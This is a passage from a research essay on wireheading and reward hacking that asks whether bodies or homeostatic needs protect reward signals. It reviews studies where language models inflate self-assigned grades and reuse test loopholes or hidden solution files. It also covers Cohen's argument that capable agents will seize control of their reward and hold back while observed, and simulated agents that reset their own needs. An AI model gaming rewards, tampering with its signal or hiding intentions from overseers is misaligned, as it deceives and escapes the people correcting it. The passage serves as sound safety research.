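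*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports the cleanest test of access. Models graded their own work, and they inflated their grades more when the grades controlled the reward than when they did not. The models, tasks and self-grading instructions were the same in both conditions, so neither a body nor greater ability can explain the difference.

Partly closing off access may achieve very little. Beigi and colleagues copied their model when it was already exploiting the tests in about 40% of cases, and closed two of the three loopholes for each copy. After 60 more steps, the copies were using the remaining loophole in 49–61% of cases, depending on the loophole. An agent's body could likewise block most routes to a fake reward and still leave an easy one open.

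Closing every loophole reduces exploitation only while the loopholes stay closed. Another copy received reward only for passing the complete tests, and its exploitation rate fell from 40% to 3%. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests, the rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 when the model was first trained. The copy had apparently kept most of what it had learned about the loopholes.

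Roth and colleagues also varied how hard the solution file was to find, from giving its location in the instructions to encrypting it, hiding it among decoys and putting the key in another folder. Models cheated less when cheating was harder. In a separate test, where models kept their memory between games of Wordle, some took several games to discover the file but almost always used it again after the first time. Amodei and colleagues had predicted in 2016 that an agent which finds an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop. A barrier that makes an exploit hard to find but easy to repeat therefore gives most of its protection before the first success.

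### An experiment that would isolate the body

None of these experiments varies whether the agent has a body. Pan and colleagues come closest, because they also varied how precisely agents could act and how well they could sense their surroundings. With finer control over acceleration, the traffic agents earned about the same flawed reward but did worse on the true objective. More COVID testing, which gave agents a better picture of infections, had a similar but smaller effect. On this limited evidence, finer control and better sensing may make exploitation slightly worse. But the case for embodiment depends mainly on the agent having needs, using up resources when it acts, being vulnerable to damage and having only one life, and Pan and colleagues did not vary those.

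A decisive experiment would train many copies of one learning program to keep a simulated robot charged, and would vary three things independently:

- Body: Some agents use energy when they act, carry damage from one attempt to the next and never get a reset. Others have the same sensors and controls but none of these burdens.
- Access: Agents can alter only the battery sensor, or also the stored reading, or also the reward code.
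- Search power: Agents get anywhere from a thousand to a hundred million attempts, with or without the ability to plan.

Embodied agents would receive less reward because of the penalties they incur, and this alone might change their behaviour. Experimenters could control for it by pairing each embodied agent with a bodiless one that loses the same amount of reward at the same moments, whatever it does. Only the embodied agent could reduce the losses by acting differently.

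The main measure would be the gap between the reward and the robot's real charge. Experimenters should also record when each agent first discovers a fake and how often it uses the fake afterwards, because a body might affect only one of these.

If a body makes no difference, exploitation should rise with search power in the same way for both groups. If a body gives complete protection, embodied agents should not exploit their rewards at any level of search or access. More likely, embodied agents will also start exploiting their rewards, but only after more searching. Suppose half of the agents without bodies find a fake within 69,000 tries and half of the embodied agents within 690,000. The body would then make finding a fake take ten times as many tries, as the formula predicts if the body reduces f from 0.00001 to 0.000001. This would be useful protection if an agent had 50,000 tries, but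 would make almost no difference if it had ten million.

Experimenters could then remove the burdens one at a time to see which matter. If the simulated body worked as well as a matching robot, that would be evidence against any special role for physical hardware. A later section covers the difficulties of experimenting on robots.

### When substrate and access go together

A body can itself determine access, which complicates the experiment. A skull, for example, is part of the body's substrate, but it also limits access by keeping electrodes out. If experimenters give both groups the same access, they remove this benefit and measure only what needs, costs and damage contribute. To measure the body's full effect, they also need a comparison in which each agent has whatever access its own construction allows. Even if poor access explains a low rate of exploitation, the body may still be relevant,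 because it may be the reason access was poor.

A proof in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* helps identify where a body could make a difference. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent can fake a reward of 1 in every situation, and honest work earns at most r < 1. Faking is then better than honest work by at least 1 − r, however much the agent values future rewards.

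A body can change this result by breaking any of the three assumptions. Effort or damage can reduce the net reward from faking below the reward from doing the task, a physical barrier can make faking unavailable, and a homeostatic reward can make doing the task as rewarding as faking. If all three assumptions still hold, the best choice stays the same, though the body may delay the agent's discovery of how to fake the reward.

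A body can reduce exploitation by limiting which ways of faking reward an agent can reach, or by making them take more effort to find and use than honest work. Greater search power can overcome some of this protection, as can another agent that finds the exploit first and passes it on.

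## Checking whether the agent would choose the fake reward

An agent may be able to get more reward by faking it than by doing its task, and still not fake it. Comparing the effort each behaviour takes shows which one the reward would strengthen if the agent tried both. Whether it tries both depends on how it chooses its actions.

Reward is always a training signal, but it is a goal only if the learner predicts the signal and acts to raise it. Sweetness may have taught a child to like her grandmother's apple pie, but when she asks for a slice, she wants the pie, not a change in her dopamine.

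### Three kinds of learner

The robot with the exposed battery sensor earned a net reward of 40 a day by docking and 55 by touching a fresh cell to the sensor's wires.

A habit learner repeats what has paid. It stores a value for each action and, after each try, moves that value part of the way towards the reward it received:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.5, the value of docking has settled at 40, and the value of touching the wires is 0, so the robot has no reason to touch them. If it touches them by accident, their value rises to 27.5, still less than docking. A second accident raises it to 41.25, and from then on the robot prefers touching the wires. Tomasik gives the example of a light-seeking robot that ends up pressed against a lightbulb forever. He thinks such learners are too simple to fake a reward on purpose, but will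 tend to get stuck on any fake reward they find by accident.

A reward planner predicts how much reward each plan would bring and picks the plan with the highest prediction. Once it has learned how the sensor is wired, it predicts 55 for the fake reward and 40 for docking, so it connects the cell without first having to discover the fake reward by accident.

A goal planner also predicts what each plan would do, but it scores the outcome against goals it has already learned. If its goal is to have charged cells, connecting a fresh cell to the sensor scores nothing, because its own cells stay at 40%. The planner may correctly predict the extra reward and still prefer to dock.

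The protection depends on what the goal refers to. Suppose a planner runs its present reward code on the battery reading it expects. Replacing the code with a constant of 1,000 then scores 0, because the reading would stay the same. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this principle current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function) in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, and describe how it avoids tampering with the reward function. The planner would still connect the fresh cell, because its present code rewards a higher reading, even a false one. To reject both fakes, its goal has to be the charge itself.

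Tomasik argues that whether an agent would choose the fake reward depends on whether it judges a change to itself by the values it has before the change or after it. He uses a version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine that makes you believe that you, your family and the world are perfectly happy. Suppose, as in one of his examples, that a mother gives her own happiness a weight of 1 and each of her two children's a weight of 0.5. If her happiness is 5 and each child's is 8, the weighted total is 13. In the machine, her happiness would rise to 10, but each child's would fall to 2 without her, for a total of 12, so she refuses. Once inside, she would believe that everyone was at 10 and put the total at 20.

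Tomasik expects agents with detailed beliefs about the world to refuse in the same way, but he calls the argument speculative and says he has heard of real AI systems that faked their own rewards.

### Byrnes's account of wireheading

On Byrnes's account, people and brain-like AIs are goal planners whose goals keep changing in response to reward. He describes the process in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, and it works roughly like this:

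1. The agent thinks of a plan, such as going out to buy sweets. The thought activates concepts in its model of the world, including "eating sweets".
2. Those concepts carry learned values, which determine how appealing the plan is.
3. The agent follows the most appealing plan, and its innate reward function responds to what happens.
4. If the reward differs from what the values predicted, a simple process adjusts the value of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

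Byrnes compares this last process to a demon that edits the agent's desires without understanding the world. When a plan valued at 10 brings a reward of −5, the demon makes that kind of plan less desirable to the agent. The agent and the demon together tend towards more reward, but the agent alone pursues whatever it currently desires.

Byrnes writes that he has never taken cocaine and feels mostly indifferent when he imagines taking it, even though he is confident it would give him very intense feelings and has read papers on how it acts in the brain. Reading about a reward hardly changes the values attached to his thoughts, but experiencing it would. He says this is why people get addicted to cocaine after using it and not after reading about it.

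A planner may also refuse a drug because it foresees that the drug would change its values. Judging by what he cares about now, Byrnes wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if changes in his brain gradually made him stop loving his children.

He distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting more reward if nothing else is at stake, from a strong one, which is wanting reward and nothing else. He thinks almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one. Three things affect whether a drive to raise the reward signal itself will form:

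- Timing. If credit goes mainly to thoughts that come slightly before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself arrives too late to get much of it.
- Order. A child learns that eating sweets predicts a certain reward. Later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict it too, but the reward no longer surprises her, so the new idea gains little value.
- Built-in bias. The updating process may favour simple sensory concepts, such as a sweet taste, over abstract ones, such as a signal in the brain.

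Direct experience of the fake reward can overcome reluctance to pursue it. In *AGI and Wireheading*, a forum discussion, Byrnes argues that before someone has tried stimulating their own reward circuits, they feel only an indirect pull from the general idea of feeling good, and concern for their family can outweigh that pull. After one try, their brain has linked the plan itself with a huge reward and keeps bringing it to mind. An intensely addicted person might be as horrified at giving up the stimulation as a parent would be at neglecting a child for it.

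One exposure to a drug is usually less decisive than that. Only about a fifth of people who ever try cocaine become dependent on it. The account is consistent with this if a single dose raises the plan's value too little to outweigh everything else. But it then needs an estimate of the size of that rise, which Byrnes doesn't give.

The account also offers less protection against gaming than against tampering. An agent tends to want whatever has reliably come just before its rewards. Suppose it gets a reward when someone presses a red button on the wall. Byrnes expects that it will probably want the button pressed and may try to seize control of it, but won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire behind it. If the designer wanted the agent to earn each press by helping people, seizing the button would defeat that purpose even if the agent left the wire alone.

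### The argument that capable agents will intervene

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) is less reassuring. It argues that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never fully separate the reward signal from what the signal represents. A large reward may mean that the world is in a good state, or sending the reward may itself be what counts. No observation can refute the second reading.

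Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1, which correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to an agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. Reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera reads. The agent can test these explanations by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will discard the first explanation. From then on, the best long-term plan is to control what the camera reads and stop anyone from interfering.

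The argument depends on six assumptions, and Cohen accepts that some agents won't meet them:

| Assumption | An agent for which it may fail |
|---|---|
| The agent thinks up explanations of its reward at least as well as a person would | A habit learner |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of finding out | A pessimistic agent, of a kind Cohen has designed, that avoids novel actions because it expects the worst plausible result |
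| It has no strong initial bias against the explanation that reward is about the signal | A program that has only ever played chess, for which "winning brings reward" is far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| Testing the explanations costs little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give it secure control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, if it cares only about rewards it gets before the door opens |
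| It can outwit the people who would stop it | An agent no more capable than they are |

A little arithmetic shows how the fourth assumption depends on planning ahead. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the explanation that reward is about the signal, g the extra reward per step it would get from controlling the signal, H the number of future steps it cares about, and c the cost of the test. The test is worth running roughly when

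p × g × H > c

With p = 0.01, g = 0.2 and c = 10, the test is worthwhile only if the agent cares about more than 5,000 future steps. If a body raises c from 10 to 100, because a failed test can injure the agent, the threshold rises to 50,000 steps. That would deter some agents, but not one that plans millions of steps ahead.

Bodily checks don't remove the ambiguity either. If the robot's software gives reward only when a voltage sensor and a current meter agree, the robot's past experience is equally consistent with reward depending on the charge and with reward depending on the two readings. The check makes the test harder to carry out but wouldn't change the outcome.

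Designers also can't easily settle the matter by showing the agent some fake rewards and marking them as wrong. Cohen considers a button that people press whenever a reward should not count. The agent can then explain its rewards as the number the camera records, except when someone presses the button. Each correction complicates this explanation, and enough of them might lead an agent to dismiss it, but Cohen leaves open whether that would work.

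### Replies to the argument

Critics reply that the argument confuses being shaped by reward with wanting it. The interviewer on Hear This Idea raised this objection with Cohen, citing Alex Turner's slogan that reward is not the optimization target. On this view, training is less like giving a dog treats than like breeding from the best dog in each litter. The dogs don't have to know or care that anyone is selecting them. Another reply uses the example of a monk who correctly predicts that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation, but declines it because he knows it would redirect his goals.

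Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out from the score what each game requires. Whatever we call its motivation, the agent treats some observation as evidence of what it should do, and it can interfere with that observation. This answer is strong for agents that must keep learning new tasks from feedback, but weaker for an agent that finished learning its goals long ago, and the monk is more like the latter.

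The interviewer also raised evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly don't care about that for its own sake. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and works only through lives people have lived, so it has had no time to adapt us to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can simulate situations that have never occurred, so it can much sooner correct a learner that isn't maximising its reward. This reply is about future algorithms, and it depends on designers letting them keep pushing the agent towards reward.

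Byrnes and Cohen differ mainly on whether the agent is uncertain about its goal. Cohen's agent is, and it treats reward as evidence of what the goal is, so covering the camera is a sensible experiment. Byrnes's agent already values the number on the box and sees covering the camera as spoiling something good. Its beliefs about the wiring are correct, and learning more about the wiring need not change what it cares about.

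The two accounts' predictions move closer together as training goes on. Byrnes accepts that an agent would wirehead if its values came to match its reward function perfectly. Both accounts also predict that an agent that tries a fake reward will be more inclined to choose it afterwards if it was rewarding enough, although Cohen's agent does so because it learned from the trial, and Byrnes's because the trial changed its desires.

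### Why people refuse, and why some don't

A mathematician would probably refuse a pill that made her feel as if she had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Responding to this example, Byrnes guesses that the innate rewards behind her work are relief from confusion and the admiration of people who matter to her. The prospect of a false memory of a proof offers her neither, and a pill that just felt as good would seem to her something like cocaine. But he suspects that some mathematicians would accept a real proof given to them in secret so that they could take the credit. So a person who refuses to tamper with her reward might still agree to game it.

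Nobody has run this as an experiment, and what people say they would refuse is a poor guide to what they do when offered a drug. Everyone who becomes addicted either agreed to a first dose or was given one, but Byrnes's account doesn't require the drug itself to have appealed to them at that point. Someone may try it to please friends, out of curiosity or on a doctor's orders, and begin to crave it only later.

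The pill helps to separate the sources of human resistance because we can stipulate that it is harmless, free and immediately available. It then has no unpleasant physical effects, such as nausea or a hangover, so if the mathematician still refuses, she must have other reasons. She may foresee that she would stop working on the real problem if she took it. She has commitments to her field and her family that she formed long before anyone offered her the pill. Other people would also think less of her, or would stop her from taking it again.

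An agent doesn't need a living body to act on any of these reasons, though a body may have helped to form them. A child learns to value particular people and activities through innate rewards such as food, warmth and company before she comes across a drug. A program could also acquire competing goals, but someone would have to provide the rewards and experiences that produce them.

Foresight and commitment also weaken as the temptation grows. The woman who could stimulate her own brain at home neglected her family. Brand's patients switched off the shocks even though they understood that they were about to injure themselves. After repeated exposure, having a body may even make the fake reward harder to give up, because withdrawal is unpleasant. So a body probably does more to discourage the first dose and limit the size of each dose than to help someone stop later.

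### The exposure test

A judge can find out which account fits a particular agent by recording the agent's choices before it has experienced the fake reward, after one accidental exposure, and after many exposures.

Engineers first train the battery robot with the sensor sealed until it docks reliably. If the robot hadn't learned to dock, they couldn't conclude that it had chosen docking over the fake reward. They then save several identical copies and expose the sensor.

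Before letting a copy of the agent choose, researchers should check that it can predict the result of touching a fresh cell to the wires. Otherwise, it may seem to refuse the fake reward only because it doesn't know what the cell would do. They should also switch off random exploration while they record its choices, so that they don't mistake a random action for a preference.

Next, the engineers move the robot's arm so that it touches the cell to the wires once, and let the robot receive the reward. They let this reward update the robot's values in some copies, while in others they freeze the values but let the robot remember what happened. If only the copies with unfrozen values become more inclined to choose the fake reward, the change came from the reward and not from new information. This control matters because the language models that Roth and colleagues tested nearly always reused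 a solution file after first finding it, perhaps only because they had learned where it was.

Finally, the engineers repeat the exposure, say 10 and then 100 times, and offer the choice again after each round. They should also vary how much work docking takes, as the researchers did with rats and sweet water. Even if the robot still docks, it may take less and less to make it switch to the fake reward.

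If the fake pays better than docking, the accounts predict different patterns:

| Kind of agent | Before exposure | After one accident | After repeated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit learner | Docks | Somewhat more likely to use the fake | Mostly uses the fake |
| Reward planner | Uses the fake once it understands how | Little change | Little change |
| Cohen's agent | Runs a test, then uses the fake | Uses the fake without needing a test of its own | Keeps using it and protects its access |
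| Byrnes's planner, with values that reward updates | Docks, although it predicts the higher reward | Pull towards the fake increases, perhaps sharply | Pull grows until it may outweigh other goals |
| Goal planner with fixed values | Docks | Docks | Docks |

The agent's choices alone don't always distinguish between the accounts. A habit learner and Byrnes's planner may both dock at first and later use the fake reward, so the judge needs to know whether the agent had correctly predicted the fake reward before first declining it.

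A more serious problem is that a very capable agent might behave well because someone is watching. Cohen argues that any visible attempt to seize the reward that falls short of full control would get the agent shut down, so it would do better to hold back. He doubts that this argument applies to agents too weak to take control. The exposure test is therefore most informative about agents of moderate ability. If a much more capable agent passes, that is weak evidence that it doesn't want the fake reward.

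### Exposure before the agent has goals

The test should cover early versions of the agent as well as the finished one. Byrnes's planner refuses the fake reward because it already values other things, but a brain-like AI starts with values that are random and therefore useless. The curiosity it needs to get started would lead it to try whatever it can reach. If that includes its own reward channel, it could find the fake reward before it has any goal that gives it a reason not to use it.

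In *AGI and Wireheading*, Byrnes expects developers to discover soon that they can't give a "baby" AI easy access to its reward channel, because it will try the channel immediately and then do nothing else. He answers "maybe, maybe not" to the question of whether a self-aware "adult" AI would use the channel if developers explained it and then opened it.

The order in which an agent learns could help the developers. If the agent first learns to predict its rewards from charged batteries or finished work, those goals get the credit, and less is left for the reward signal itself. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes also suggests finding the agent's concept of its own reward signal and fixing its desirability at neutral, though he doesn't say how to find that concept.

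A human infant has similar protection without any such technique. Her skull keeps her from reaching her own reward circuits, and adults lock drugs away until she has had years to learn to care about other things. Only the first of these protections comes from her body, and a robot that can open its own casing on its first day has neither.

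## Testing a simulated body with needs

Researchers can use a simulation instead of a robot to test how well needs protect a reward signal. The simulation tracks each need as a number and can calculate homeostatic reward directly from it. An agent can collect only a limited amount of this reward, which may give it less reason to cheat. Recent experiments suggest that the limit prevents less exploitation than one would hope.

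### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body by a list of quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point. They combine the distances from all the set points into a single number, the drive:

D = (Σ |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine how fast the drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. The reward for an action is then the drive before it minus the drive after it:

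reward = D(before) − D(after)

If n > m > 1, food earns more reward when the animal is hungrier, and less when it is also thirsty. These settings also make an agent cautious. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to prefer the steadier of two compartments that supplied the same energy on average, because a rare large deviation is penalized more than frequent small ones.

For a simple example, suppose an agent has one need with a set point of 10, and the drive is just the distance from it:

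| Step | Event | Level | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4 | 6 | |
| 1 | Eats 5 units | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | Uses up 3 units | 6 | 4 | −3 |
| 3 | Eats 4 units | 10 | 0 | 4 |

The rewards add up to 6, which is the drive the agent started with. They have to, because every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(6 − 1) + (1 − 4) + (4 − 0) = 6 − 0

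The agent's total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive, however many steps it takes. Since the drive can't fall below zero, no strategy, including tampering, can collect more than the starting drive. An agent that overwrites its level with 10 on the first step earns 6 immediately. It can overwrite the level again whenever the level falls, but this only regains the reward lost during the fall.

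Chase Metoyer proves in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that discounting doesn't raise the limit either. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three steps in the table are worth 5 − 2.7 + 3.24 = 5.54. Tampering, by overwriting the level on the first step and keeping it there, is worth 6, only 0.46 more.

Keramati and Gutkin argue that some discounting is necessary. Without it, a path that takes the body close to death and back yields the same total reward as a direct path to the set point, because both paths start and end in the same states.

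### How the limit can fail

The limit holds only if the reward code subtracts as much when the drive rises as it adds when the drive falls. If the code in the example subtracted nothing, the agent would receive 9 instead of 6, and more with every further cycle of hunger and eating. The limit also starts again whenever somebody resets the agent's needs without counting the change as a loss. A simulated agent that plays a thousand episodes can therefore collect its starting drive as reward a thousand times, rather than once as it would in a single uninterrupted life.

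Basing reward on an estimate is more dangerous. An animal tastes food well before its body has absorbed it, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain calculates reward from what the taste predicts, while the body's level changes by what the food contains. Suppose the agent in the example drinks a sweetener that tastes like 2 units of food but contains none. Its level stays at 4, but the taste predicts that each sip will reduce its drive from 6 to 4, so each sip gives a reward of 2. A hundred sips give a total reward of 200, although the starting drive was only 6.

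Keramati and Gutkin attribute animals' liking for saccharin to this kind of overestimate. They say that seeking reward keeps the body stable only if the estimates are unbiased. They also model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus to its reward. An agent offered this food ate past its set point and stayed above it. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point, a bonus of 4 on a portion worth 2 units has the same effect as raising the set point by 1.

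The reward probably doesn't depend on taste alone. In the sugar experiments described earlier, mice learned to lick an empty spout for sugar that went straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin rely on a different experiment, in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered to the stomach. Like taste, the gut's sugar sensors respond before the body has used the energy, and MDG can fool them. The limit therefore holds for a program that calculates reward from its actual stored needs, but probably not for an animal, which has to rely on early signs.

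### Giving an agent a button that resets its needs

Metoyer tested whether the limit protects a reward in practice. The experiments used two puzzles from MiniGrid, a collection of small worlds in which an agent moves from square to square and sees only a patch of 7 by 7 squares. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Solving a puzzle gives a reward between 0.1 and 1, and faster solutions give a higher reward.

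Metoyer added three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Seeing a new view relieves the first a little, picking up an object relieves the second, and opening or closing a door relieves the third. (KeyCorridor counts only the key and the opening of the locked door.) Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step, up to a maximum of 1. The drive is the sum of their squares, so it starts at

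0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75

and an agent can earn at most 0.75 per episode from its needs, on top of the reward for solving the puzzle.

MiniGrid's seventh action, "done", normally has no effect in these puzzles. In half of the DoorKey comparison, Metoyer made it set all three needs to zero, so taking it at the start of an episode immediately earns the full 0.75. This is input tampering because it changes the needs that the reward code reads without changing the code itself.

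The agents learned by PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts behaviour in small steps. Each run lasted two million steps. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of its recent attempts, averaged over the last tenth of training. Metoyer tried two growth rates for the needs, and trained with and without normalization, which rescales the learner's estimates of how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. The DoorKey results were:

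| Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved without reset | Solved with reset | Share of steps spent on reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27.0% |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18.9% |

In total, agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. They solved KeyCorridor in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and none of 20 with it. Metoyer had predicted about six successes there.

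### The agents failed although solving paid more

Solving the puzzle earned more reward than resetting needs, so a larger reward for resetting does not explain the result. An agent that never solves the puzzle can earn at most 0.75. The typical shortest solution to DoorKey takes 17 steps, which earns about 0.98 for the puzzle alone, or 0.83 after discounting.

That comparison leaves out the reward an agent loses as its needs grow on the way to the goal. Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts of both puzzles and replayed it with the needs included. With the reset available, the best plan on every layout was to press the button once or twice and then solve the puzzle, which earned at least 1.46. The trained DoorKey agents earned only 0.69 to 0.72 on the same layouts, so they failed to learn a plan that would have earned them more reward.

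It is also too strong to say that the agents learned to tamper. An agent that picks among seven actions at random presses the button on 14.3% of its steps, and the trained agents pressed it less often than that when needs grew slowly. The trained agents' choices were still almost random at the end of training. Metoyer measured this by entropy, which is 0 for an agent that always makes the same choice and 1.946 for one that chooses evenly among seven actions. The four groups with a working reset had typical entropies between 1.84 and 1.94.

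The button did affect what the agents learned, though. In three of the four settings, agents with a working button pressed it far more often than matching agents whose button had no effect. They also picked up the puzzle's key in 73–92% of episodes, but opened the door in only 14–17%.

Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already collected most of the reward from needs. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in 640 steps, so its needs never grow much. Reaching the goal gives a large reward but rarely happens by chance, and the frequent small rewards for pressing the button may outweigh it. The training records fit this explanation. All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal at least once, and they typically first did so after about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had begun to learn the solution before failing. Metoyer did not test the explanation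 or measure how much reward a fully random agent would get.

This failure is different from the exploitation that Cohen and Byrnes discuss. Their agents choose a fake reward because they predict it or because it has changed what they want, while Metoyer's agents mostly never learned enough to have a real choice. The result is equally bad for someone who wants the puzzle solved, but the remedy may be different.

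### A price on each reset

Metoyer then charged the agents for pressing the button in DoorKey, with slow-growing needs and normalization on:

| Cost per press | Solved | Share of steps spent on reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

A cost of 0.1 was enough to get agents solving the puzzle again in every run, although seven of the 20 still pressed the button at least once per episode. Agents also learned more slowly at this cost. Averaged over all of training, they succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 82% at a cost of 1 and 90% for agents without a reset.

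The cost condition from earlier applies to the best plan, which gains almost nothing from tampering. On a simplified grid, Metoyer calculated that the reset added only 0.012 to the best plan's value, and that the plan would no longer include it if a press cost more than about 0.0114. At a cost of 0.01, the best plan still presses the button once and then solves the puzzle, but PPO failed in 17 of 20 runs. Comparing the best plans would therefore not have predicted the failure.

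The penalty's effect on a random agent may explain the results better. At 0.01 per press, an agent that presses the button 91 times loses 0.91, which roughly cancels the 0.75 it can earn from its needs. At 0.1 per press, it loses 9.1, so it has a strong and immediate reason to stop. If this is right, a penalty works on a learner like this by greatly reducing the reward for aimless behaviour. Metoyer expected only three successes at a penalty of 0.1 and tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.1, so we don't know how large the penalty has to be.

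The penalty worked without making tampering impossible, which is encouraging for the idea that a body could protect reward signals. The energy an animal or robot uses on each attempt could play the same role. But the agents received the penalty immediately and could not avoid it, unlike Brand's patients, who could switch off the shocks.

### What the needs contributed

Needs helped the agents as long as the agents couldn't reset them. With normalization on, agents that received only the puzzle reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding slow-growing needs raised this to 20 of 20, but giving agents a free reset for those needs lowered it to 1 of 20, worse than with the puzzle reward alone.

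Agents whose needs never grew back solved the puzzle slightly sooner than agents whose needs did, after about 283,000 steps compared with 312,000. The benefit therefore did not come from the needs returning, which is the part most like a body. Metoyer had predicted the opposite and concludes that the needs helped by rewarding the agents once for useful actions such as picking up the key.

Fast-growing needs also led some agents to game their reward without any reset. They repeatedly picked up the key and dropped it for hundreds of steps, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. With normalization on, none of the 20 agents were still doing this at the end of training when needs grew by 1/160 per step, compared with four of 20 at 1/60 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

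This gaming didn't benefit the agents. In a test with even faster growth, gaming agents lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode from their needs, because the other two needs stayed near their maximum while the agents played with the key. Gaming also depended on the details of training. It disappeared when Metoyer switched normalization off, and in KeyCorridor it appeared early in training and then mostly stopped.

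A reward without a limit was easier to game. Metoyer gave other agents a fixed bonus for each event, with no deductions. Even with normalization off, all 20 gamed it, picking up the key about 297 times per episode and earning 77 units of bonus. The limit on homeostatic reward seems useful, but it restricts how much an agent can gain from an exploit without preventing the agent from getting stuck on one.

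### How much weight the experiments can bear

*Satisfied, Not Solving* has one author and tests one algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout. Changing how strongly PPO encourages random exploration might affect the results a lot, since the failed agents acted almost at random. Both puzzles are small, and the agents could always reset with one press.

Metoyer says he wrote down predictions before each round of experiments, but there is no independent evidence of the timing. He grouped the predictions into 23 hypotheses and reports all nine that the results did not support, including those about KeyCorridor gaming and the price of 0.1. The calculation that solving yields more reward came after the experiments. A programming fault also hid door events during the first episode of each training environment, and Metoyer can't rule out that it affected learning. Chance is an unlikely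 explanation for the main result, because the effect is very large and appears in both puzzles, but the result could still be specific to PPO.

Metoyer makes no claim about evolved rewards, and the experiments don't test a body in the full sense, because the needs are numbers that affect only the reward. An animal that reset its hunger without eating would eventually starve, but these agents could keep their needs at zero forever and lose nothing. The simulation included no damage and no true need that could differ from the stored number. The experiments therefore test homeostatic reward when agents can very easily change their stored needs. They don't show whether the other burdens of a body would have prevented the failure.

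### Simulated bodies that work as intended

Other researchers have built simulated agents whose needs successfully guide their behaviour, but most of these agents had no way to cheat. Keramati and Gutkin trained an agent on a cue that preceded an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The agent learned to warm itself before its temperature fell, as rats do. In another simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point without knowing which direction was dangerous. Over a million steps, it never moved more than 40 units from the set point. It was unlikely to take many steps in the wrong direction before turning back, and each such step taught it that the direction was bad.

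If that result held in richer settings, an agent could learn to protect its body without first coming close to death. But the simulated agent's level changed by only one unit at a time. A poison or a fall can take a body from safe to dead in a single step, which leaves no chance to learn on the way.

Researchers have since combined homeostatic reward with neural networks. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses it to model how animals feed over long periods. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) multiplies the fall in drive by a constant, which scales the limit equally, and describes the agent as having a vulnerable body. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes the same framework for future AI and autonomous robots. These papers support the idea that a few needs can organise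 a lot of behaviour. They are weak evidence about exploitation, since an agent without access to its stored needs can't show whether it would tamper with them.

Maass, Janzen and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Afferent Architectures*, come closer to a body that can be hurt. Their agent controls a simulated human body over several decades, during which strain causes lasting damage. The agent can't observe the damage directly. Instead, it has artificial nerves that produce a warning signal between 0 and 1. Leaving out a term for remembered injuries, its reward is

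reward = task reward − a × warning signal − b × new damage

where a and b set the size of each penalty. An evolutionary process improves the nerves between lifetimes, and reinforcement learning improves behaviour within each one. Maass and colleagues report that the agents adapted to the ageing body, with a 23% reduction in high-risk actions.

If the agent found a way to silence its artificial nerves, it would escape the first penalty but still incur the separate penalty for new damage. Maass and colleagues include the damage term to keep learning tied to the state of the body. Their agent has no action that silences the nerves, so this protection against exploitation is untested. It also relies on an exact measure of damage from the simulator.

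### Benchmarks with bounded needs

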